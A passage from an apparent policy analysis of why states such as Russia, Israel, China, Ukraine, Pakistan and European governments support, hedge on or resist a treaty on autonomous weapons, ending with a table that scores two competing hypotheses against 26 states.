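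Russia's papers for the expert group say that the commander who assigns a mission must answer for it, but that each state may decide for itself how to exercise control. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) lists the methods Russia considers adequate, including restricting a weapon to certain targets, areas or times, testing it, training its operators and being able to switch it off. Treaty supporters want many of the same measures. The disagreement is largely about whether other states may set a minimum and complain when Russia falls short.

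Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who acknowledged in a UN debate in May 2023 that human control was the priority for many delegations, then said, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different." The remark is good evidence that Russia ranks human control below other aims, but not that it wants weapons that nobody commands.

Russia has no general objection to new arms treaties. With China, it has long promoted a binding ban on placing weapons in space. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's resolution against being the first to put weapons there passed by 121 votes to 52, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France objected that the proposed treaty didn't define a space weapon and had no reliable way to verify compliance. New Zealand complained that the resolution ignored anti-satellite weapons launched from the ground,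 which Russia has tested. Russia's claim that existing law is sufficient is therefore specific to autonomous weapons, and probably reflects what it expects to gain from them.

### Why Russia's losses haven't changed its position

Russia's losses have not made it more willing to accept limits, contrary to what the threatened-incumbent hypothesis predicts. Russia opposed new rules in the years before the 2022 invasion, when its armour and fleet were largely intact, and it was still blocking them in November 2026.

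The simplest explanation is that the proposed limits wouldn't have saved those forces, because a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave piloted drones, missiles and mines legal. L is therefore small for Russia, even though its losses are large.

Russia's expected gain from military AI has meanwhile grown. Before the invasion of Ukraine, Chatham House (2021) wrote that Russia wanted advanced technology to offset the advantages of stronger rivals. *Why Do Great Powers Struggle Against Smaller States* (Takahama, 2026) cites an April 2026 CSIS analysis that describes uncrewed systems and AI as two of Russia's main military priorities. Russia's heavy troop losses also make drones that need no operator more attractive.

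Fear of cheating is a plausible reason too, since Russia would hardly trust Ukraine to keep a promise about software during a war. But it seems to matter less than the gain. Russia's explanation of its 2024 vote doesn't complain about verification, and its space proposal has the weakness that a state worried about cheating would be expected to fix. (The Western governments suspect that Russia may plan to break its own rule by putting a nuclear weapon in orbit, in which case weak verification would suit it.)

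Anna Nadibaidze, who wrote *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022), studied Russia's statements to the CCW from 2014 to 2022 and argued that its position follows from its identity as a great power. Russia wants a world with several centres of power, and wants other states to recognise it as an equal in running that world.

Some later behaviour fits this account. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), Russia objected that a resolution on military AI promoted an "exclusively Western approach". A quarrel over status also delayed the November 2026 conference. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU*, reports that Russia wanted to restrict when observers could speak, chiefly because the European Union had used its time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Two smaller CCW meetings had ended the week before without adopting an agenda.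 The dispute had little to do with autonomous weapons, so not every Russian objection that month should be counted as a defence of them.

Identity explains why Russia insists on consensus better than it explains why Russia opposes the rules themselves. The Soviet Union cared at least as much about equal status and signed several nuclear treaties, partly because they confirmed that status. A great power could accept limits on autonomous weapons for the same reason if it thought they served its interests. Any state that expects to be outvoted also has a simpler reason to prefer the CCW, where it has a veto.

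Russia's position thus contradicts the simple version of the threatened-incumbent hypothesis, in which exposed forces are enough to make a state want limits, but it is consistent with a version in which support also depends on how much of the damage a particular limit would prevent. A better test would be a proposal to ban all small armed drones, including piloted ones, because such a ban would protect Russian armour. Russia might still refuse, since its own army depends on these drones.

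### Israel's position

Israel's main public reason is that it considers existing humanitarian law sufficient, a view the Straits Times also attributes to the United States and Russia. All three also declined to sign the declaration on responsible military AI at the February 2026 summit in Spain, according to Hiebert, even though the declaration was not legally binding.

Israel's military interests are clearer than its reasoning. It has about 10 million people, against roughly 90 million in Iran, and relies heavily on reservists who must leave their jobs to fight. Both facts make machines that replace soldiers more appealing. Israel has also been fighting for most of the past three years, so a new rule could affect its operations immediately.

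Several of Israel's enemies are armed groups, which can't join the CCW. Even if Iran accepted a protocol and kept to it, Israel might expect Hezbollah to ignore it. With such groups, the chance that a rival won't comply is close to 1, however good the inspections are.

Israel also has a commercial reason to resist limits. It is one of the world's ten largest arms exporters, and its firms have sold loitering munitions abroad since the 1990s. A ban could close some of that market, and even a rule on use could make buyers hesitate.

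A treaty that required only human approval would not restrict Israel's AI-enabled targeting system, Lavender, but one that required meaningful human control might, because other governments could argue that the 20-second checks reported from Gaza were too short. Israel therefore has reason to resist a demanding standard of human control even if it never uses a fully autonomous weapon.

This evidence fits the capability hypothesis, and a shortage of soldiers strengthens the effect. Israel is a poor test of the threatened-incumbent hypothesis, because the main threat to its air bases is ballistic missiles, which no proposal on autonomous weapons would restrict. Israel's shift from abstaining to voting no in 2025 may have been for diplomatic reasons, since its closest ally, the United States, also switched to voting no that year.

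### How treaty supporters answer

The Red Cross, which helps oversee the Geneva Conventions, says that humanitarian law doesn't sufficiently address the specific risks of autonomous weapons. Existing rules forbid a commander to cause excessive civilian harm, but they don't specify how well the commander must understand a weapon before launching it. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to ban systems that people can't adequately understand, predict or control, and systems that target people. Human Rights Watch (2026) also wants rules that make such weapons traceable and explainable.

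Traceability matters to the American claim that people stay accountable, because a court usually needs evidence of intent or recklessness to convict someone of a war crime. If software attacked a bus for reasons nobody could have foreseen, existing law would still apply, but the commander, the operator and the programmer might all be innocent.

The existing law that the three states cite also has a gap. The explicit duty to review new weapons comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Russia has joined the protocol, but the United States and Israel have never ratified it. The Pentagon does review its weapons, but under its own policy, which it can change.

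The objection that a treaty would bind only the law-abiding counts equally against the humanitarian law that the United States wants to rely on. Americans could answer that cheating on limits to military AI is easier to hide, because bombing a hospital leaves evidence, whereas an outsider may never learn which software mode a drone was in. That is a serious objection to an unverifiable treaty, but voluntary principles don't solve the problem. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that a state could endorse them and then "violate them with impunity".

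Supporters also dispute the precision argument, since an accurate weapon protects civilians only if the person using it wants to protect them. In 2025, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in Ukraine, 120% more casualties than the year before, according to *No New Rules Needed*. UN and Human Rights Watch investigators found that Russian operators had deliberately hunted civilians.

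But these figures are weak evidence against autonomy. Most of the drones, including the fibre-optic ones that no jammer could cut off, had pilots watching live video, and this human control made the attacks worse. The figures show that neither precision nor human control is enough on its own. To test the American claim, researchers would have to compare error rates for autonomous and piloted weapons in similar attacks, and no army has published such a comparison.

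Gaza is better evidence against the flexible American standard. *Human Responsibility Retained* argues that a duty to use "appropriate" judgment can become a formality when software proposes more targets than people can examine. The Cipher Brief makes the same point about the front in Ukraine, where attacks can come faster than people can react. To prevent this, a treaty would need a standard more precise than the word "meaningful", such as a minimum review of each target.

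Some people would want to ban autonomous weapons even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers, because they think no machine should decide to kill a person. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament*, from the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, calls this view "rather radical". Russia's government says that moral principles alone can't justify a ban. Yet the United States, Russia and Israel all accepted the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, which was based largely on repugnance at the weapons, though they gave up very little by doing so.

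### The limits they do want

All three states have sought to keep weapons away from their enemies. In a speech to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States (2025) called for more action against arms that reach criminals and terrorists, and praised the expert group on autonomous weapons as the best forum for discussing those weapons. In 2015 it voted for a binding Security Council embargo on arms for the Houthis, while Russia abstained. The Houthis later fired drones and missiles at American warships. Israel has long demanded enforcement of the 2006 Security Council resolution that forbids supplying weapons to Hezbollah.

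The United States provides the clearest case of an incumbent trying to limit an autonomous weapon that threatened its own assets. Israel sold China the radar-hunting Harpy in the 1990s. When Israel began further work on those munitions, the United States objected that China could use them in a war over Taiwan, and in 2005 it suspended some defence cooperation with Israel. Israel then tightened its export controls, so the United States protected its own radars and those of its partners without accepting any limit on its own weapons.

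The United States has been less strict about export limits when they reduce American sales. In 2020 it loosened its interpretation of an international arrangement on missile exports so that American firms could sell more large drones.

Export limits worked reasonably well on the Harpy, a specialised munition whose only supplier depended on American goodwill. They work badly on small drones, because an armed group can download the software and assemble the drones from commercial motors and cameras.

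## Why do other states support limits or hedge?

Only a few governments vote against limits on autonomous weapons. The rest either want treaty negotiations to begin or hedge, accepting more talks without committing to a treaty. Most supporters of negotiations have little prospect of building advanced autonomous weapons. Nearly all the states that could build them hedge, including several with tanks and ships that drones could destroy.

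Some of the best evidence comes from speeches at a meeting in Geneva in September 2026, the week after the CCW's expert group agreed its text. Each government had five minutes to say what it wanted from the November conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an unofficial, machine-made transcript of these speeches, so individual words may be slightly wrong.

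### China's very narrow ban

In April 2018 China told the expert group that it wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. Its position paper that month listed five features of such a weapon: it is lethal, it works without human control throughout its task, "there is no way to terminate the device" once it starts, it kills regardless of the circumstances or target, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations.

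Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features. If a ban covers only such weapons, a munition that finds and attacks tanks by itself stays legal as long as its operator can call it back.

Under a ban this narrow, Taiwan and the United States could still use autonomous drones against Chinese landing ships, so it wouldn't protect China's fleet. But it would leave China's drone industry unrestricted, which would protect the country's lead in drones. It also helps China's image, since Beijing can say that it supports a ban while the United States opposes one. The narrow definition serves both aims while giving up almost nothing, so it isn't evidence of which matters more to Beijing.

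China's position has since moved a little. In 2022 it proposed separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones and regulating the acceptable ones, but its description of the unacceptable ones stayed close to the 2018 list. In September 2026 it joined the consensus on the expert group's text. The following week its delegate favoured new rules for emerging technologies, but asked only for "a commonly acceptable plan of work". China's narrow definition may therefore matter less than it did, although it is much harder to agree on which weapons to ban than on which to discuss.

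### Why Ukraine might accept a rule on use

Ukraine has as much reason as any state to want autonomy, because it is short of soldiers and its drones fly through Russian jamming. Yet it hasn't joined the states that oppose limits. It voted for the first General Assembly resolution in 2023 and abstained in 2024. In November 2025 it endorsed a working paper by the European Union (2025) that called the CCW "an essential and integral part" of humanitarian law. This record places Ukraine among the hedgers, but doesn't show which weapons it would give up.

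The decision rule used earlier suggests that Ukraine should refuse any limit, because it has few legacy assets to protect and expects Russia to cheat. But the rule leaves out what a state gains by pleasing its allies, such as money, weapons and export orders. If A stands for that gain, a state backs a limit if:

L + A > G + pH + D

As before, L is the legacy value preserved, G the gain given up, p the chance of undetected cheating, H the harm from it, and D the harm from exposed secrets. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that L and D are zero and that Russia is certain to cheat, so p is 1. For Ukraine, a full ban might mean a G of 8 and an H of 10, so A would have to exceed 18. With a rule that a person must choose each target, G might be only 1, because Ukrainian pilots mostly do this already, and H might be 3, so A would have to exceed only 4. European governments pay for much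 of Ukraine's defence, so they might persuade it to accept the rule but probably not the ban.

Article 7 of the CCW also makes a protocol less risky for a state like Ukraine. A protocol binds its parties towards each other, but binds them towards an outsider only if the outsider accepts and applies it. If Russia stayed out of a protocol on autonomous weapons, the protocol wouldn't restrict Ukraine's use of them against Russia, though Ukraine would still have to worry that Russia might join and cheat.

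The landmine convention has no such clause, and five European states have left it because of the Russian threat. In March 2026 ThePrint described these withdrawals as part of the difficult conditions for the Geneva talks. States near Russia therefore have a practical reason to want any new rules made inside the CCW. That may be why several of them, including Ukraine, abstained when the Assembly set up talks elsewhere.

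Rules can have commercial advantages too. *UNGA 1C80*, a Dutch government speech to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, recognises the "military necessity of autonomous capabilities" but calls for clear measures where existing law falls short, partly to give industry a framework for responsible innovation. A manufacturer that knows the rules in advance can design one weapon that many allied governments will buy.

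### Poland, the Baltic states, South Korea and Turkey

Poland has been more reluctant to support limits than the other states on NATO's eastern edge. In 2023 it joined the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Australia and Canada in proposing draft articles that mostly applied existing humanitarian law to autonomous weapons. It abstained again in the UN General Assembly in 2025, when Ukraine and the Baltic states did not.

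Poland and the Baltic states didn't give their own speeches in the September debate, so the EU spoke for them. The EU said its members were "fully committed to building on this positive outcome", but didn't ask for negotiations. Austria and Ireland, both EU members, did ask for them in their own speeches. The joint statement was probably as far as all 27 governments could go together. Poland may have been one of the governments that opposed a stronger one, but Germany's own speech was as cautious as the joint statement.

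South Korea faces a much larger North Korean army, and a falling birth rate has cut its own forces by about a fifth in six years, to around 450,000. Machines that replace soldiers therefore appeal to it strongly. In September its ambassador called the expert group "the most appropriate forum" and hoped for constructive discussions, but did not ask for a treaty. South Korea follows the details closely. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) found that by the last morning of the group's final session, only South Korea, Russia and the United States had spoken ten times or more.

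Turkey called the agreed elements "a solid basis for carrying this work forward", according to another United Nations transcript, but didn't say where the work should lead. It has arms exports to protect, and some of its products are close to what a treaty would restrict. UN investigators wrote in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions in Libya could attack without a data link to their operators. By abstaining in the Assembly, Turkey avoids either endorsing or openly opposing limits on such weapons.

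A government that fears a powerful neighbour may still support limits. Norway borders Russia and makes advanced missiles, but its delegate said in September that its priority was a mandate to negotiate. Norway, Brazil and Ireland had drafted a statement for 47 states asking for negotiations based on the expert group's text. Norway has also stayed in the landmine convention, which neighbouring Finland has left. The most likely explanation is Norway's long record of humanitarian diplomacy, which includes hosting the conference that adopted the landmine convention and launching the talks that led to the ban on cluster munitions.

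### India, Pakistan and Iran

India and Pakistan come closest to a controlled comparison. They share a long border, and both have nuclear weapons and large tank forces. They used drones against each other during their brief conflict in May 2025, and neither has joined the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Yet Pakistan became the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, in 2013, and proposed a legal instrument to the expert group in 2023, while India voted against that year's Assembly resolution.

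The larger differences between India and Pakistan are in size and industry. India has nearly six times Pakistan's population, spends roughly nine times as much on defence and has a far bigger software industry. If both countries are free to develop autonomous weapons, India can expect to pull ahead. Exposed tanks can't explain why the two countries take different positions on limits, because both have them, and neither can humanitarian tradition, given their record on mines.

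Suppose L is 6 for both countries, pH is 3, and A and D are zero. If India expects a gain of 8 from its own AI forces, it compares 6 with 11 and refuses a limit. If Pakistan expects a gain of only 2, it compares 6 with 5 and accepts. In practice, Pakistan can import drones from China and Turkey, which may raise its expected gain. If Pakistan became less willing to accept a treaty as those imports improved, that would be good evidence for the capability hypothesis.

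Pakistan has put considerable diplomatic effort into its position. Only Russia and Austria spoke more often than Pakistan at the expert group's March 2026 session, according to Automated Decision Research.

India has softened its opposition since 2023. In September it welcomed the group's first agreed description of the weapons and the idea of banning some and regulating others. But it also said that states live with "differing security realities", and in the same speech praised the CCW's protocol on mines for respecting the defence needs of countries with long borders. India seems comfortable with rules that govern how a weapon is used without banning it. It has also long argued that new rules shouldn't widen the technology gap between states, as one would expect from a country hoping to catch up with the leaders.

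A treaty on autonomous weapons could both hurt and help Iran. Iran has used drones and missiles against much stronger forces, so its situation resembles that of France, which defended the submarine in the 1920s as a weapon for weaker navies. Most Iranian drones fly to fixed coordinates and would probably remain legal under a treaty, but it could prevent Iran from later using drones that find moving warships on their own. It could also restrict American weapons that hunt for Iranian launchers. Iran abstained in all three plenary votes. It isn't a party to the CCW, so it can't block a decision there, and voting no in the Assembly would now put it on the same side as the United States and Israel.

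### France, Germany, Italy and Britain

In 2023 France, Germany, Italy and four smaller European states proposed banning autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. States would have to keep enough human control over other autonomous weapons to comply with humanitarian law, for instance by limiting the targets, area and length of an attack.

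These countries would give up little under the ban, since their generals don't want weapons that nobody commands. The strictness of the second set of rules matters more. France, for example, supports the approach but can still gain from autonomy. It rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but is willing to develop partially autonomous ones, which carry out some tasks themselves within limits that a commander sets.

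In September, France wanted "a new mandate to discuss a future instrument", Italy hoped to agree on "further steps", and Germany spoke of finding consensus, but none of the three asked for treaty negotiations. France and Germany had written a working paper with Belgium and Singapore that set out the conference's options without recommending one. Belgium later joined the seven states that proposed negotiating a protocol, but France and Germany did not.

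Alliances probably matter here, because all three countries would fight alongside the United States in a major war, and a treaty that the United States did not join could leave NATO forces working under different rules. Japan, another American ally, argued more generally for patience, saying that rules on which all 128 parties agree, "including major players", would be more effective. But waiting for everyone to agree lets the least willing government decide how much the others can do. Panama complained in the same debate that some states were using consensus as a veto.

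Britain has been more reluctant to accept new law than a standard of human involvement. Its policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A draft of the expert group's text, quoted by ThePrint, used similar wording, calling for "context appropriate human judgment and control". But British governments have argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and Britain helped propose the American-backed draft articles in 2023.

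This leaves Britain free to decide how much human involvement a situation requires. It has a small army and plans to fight alongside American forces, so it has reasons to keep that freedom. Unlike the United States, it hasn't voted against the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons.

### Why the majority wants a treaty

The governments that want a treaty mostly give moral and legal reasons. Austria told the September meeting that drawing a line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons was "a legal, ethical, and moral imperative". Sri Lanka said machines must never have the authority to make life-and-death decisions without human intervention. Cuba argued that an algorithm can't replace ethical judgment.

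They argue that existing law assumes a human decision that may no longer take place. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that most governments at the November conference thought the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Mexico said that human judgment and control are needed both to comply with the law and to hold someone responsible when an attack breaks it. Sri Lanka wants a treaty to ban both weapons that operate outside human control and autonomous weapons that target people directly. Under the second ban, an autonomous weapon could attack an empty radar station but not a group of soldiers.

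Several of these governments have taken similar positions on other weapons. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico were among the six states that led the 2016 UN General Assembly resolution to start talks on a nuclear weapons ban. Belgium was the first country to ban anti-personnel mines, in 1995, and cluster munitions, in 2006. Nuclear weapons and cluster munitions have very different effects on a state's older forces, so this consistency suggests that these governments mean what they say.

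But these states would also give up very little by accepting limits. Panama has no army, and Austria and Ireland are neutral countries with small armed forces. Brazil has a larger military and a substantial arms industry, but no likely enemy that would force it to buy autonomous weapons. Strong principles are easier to act on when a state has little to lose, though they can still be sincere. Norway is better evidence that principles can outweigh military interests, because it faces Russia and could help build these weapons.

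Some supporters of limits expect these weapons to be used against them. Palestine's delegate said that states test new weapons mainly on people in the Global South, including Palestinians, then market them as "battle-tested". The Philippines described the continuing danger from improvised bombs in its region, and Mexican criminal gangs already drop explosives from drones. A treaty wouldn't bind gangs or armed groups, but it could leave them fewer weapons and less software to steal or copy. A country that expects to be a target and has no chance of leading in the technology has a strong interest in limits, even if it owns no tanks.

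Campaigners have also helped, though it is hard to say how much. Before the November conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked governments to resist any weakening of the expert group's text, to tell the Assembly that they intended to negotiate, and to support a new protocol. Several governments did so, but Austria and Brazil had been calling for a treaty since 2018, so the requests may have done more to coordinate existing supporters than to win new ones.

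The campaign's research arm, Automated Decision Research, keeps a count of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. It reached 46 by the end of 2025, then rose by 26 in March 2026 and by four in September:

46 + 26 + 4 = 76

About two-thirds of all states, 130, back a binding instrument. Statements on behalf of groups, including one from the African parties to the CCW, helped raise that total. They allow a government to be counted without speaking itself, so some of this support may be shallow. The governments that take part most seem less supportive. Half of the 26 that spoke most in March backed a binding instrument. One likely reason is that states that make weapons have more at stake and therefore speak more often.

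Supporters also differ in how far they would go. South Africa wanted talks to continue until states agreed on a mandate to negotiate. The 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted at the November conference included some that were merely open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to JURIST.

The treaty's supporters haven't used Article 8 of the CCW, which allows a majority of the parties to call a special conference on a new protocol. Of the 76 states willing to negotiate, 70 belong to the CCW, more than half of its 128 parties. Palestine had asked for such a conference if the November meeting failed. A special conference would probably still need consensus to adopt a protocol, but calling one would at least force a decision. Instead, the supporters accepted two more years of talks, and negotiators told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the compromise was better than nothing. Many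 supporters seem to care more about including the major powers than about getting a treaty quickly.

### Counting the predictions

The table tests the two hypotheses against 26 states. A state supports limits if it has asked for negotiations on an instrument or has proposed a binding one. It resists if it voted against both the 2025 and 2026 Assembly resolutions. Every other state hedges.

For the count, the threatened-incumbent hypothesis predicts support only from states whose existing forces could lose much of their value, and the capability hypothesis predicts resistance only from states able to build the weapons well. Both criteria require judgment. Russia is a borderline case on the second because it mass-produces drones but has weak AI.

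| States | Much legacy value at risk? | Able to build the weapons well? | Actual position | Threatened-incumbent hypothesis | Capability hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia | Yes | Yes | Resist | 2 misses | 2 fits |
| Israel | No | Yes | Resists | 1 fit | 1 fit |
| China, India, South Korea, Turkey | Yes | Yes | Hedge | 4 misses | 4 misses |
| Britain, France, Germany, Italy | Yes | Yes | Hedge | 4 misses | 4 misses |
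| Ukraine | No | Yes | Hedges | 1 fit | 1 miss |
| Poland | Yes | No | Hedges | 1 miss | 1 fit |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Iran | No | No | Hedge | 4 fits | 4 fits |
| Pakistan | Yes | No | Supports | 1 fit | 1 fit |
| Norway | No | Yes | Supports | 1 miss | 1 miss |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | No | No | Support | 7 misses | 7 fits |
| **Total** | | | | **7 fits, 19 misses** | **16 fits, 10 misses** |

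The capability hypothesis stays ahead whether hedging counts as mild resistance (20 fits against 7) or mild support (16 fits against 11).

But the hypothesis's score depends heavily on the last group of seven states, which are in the table because they sponsored the proposal for a protocol. Adding more small supporters would raise the score further but barely test the hypothesis. Among the 13 states that could build the weapons well, only three resist, nine hedge and Norway supports negotiations. Among the 12 with much legacy value at risk, only Pakistan supports negotiations.
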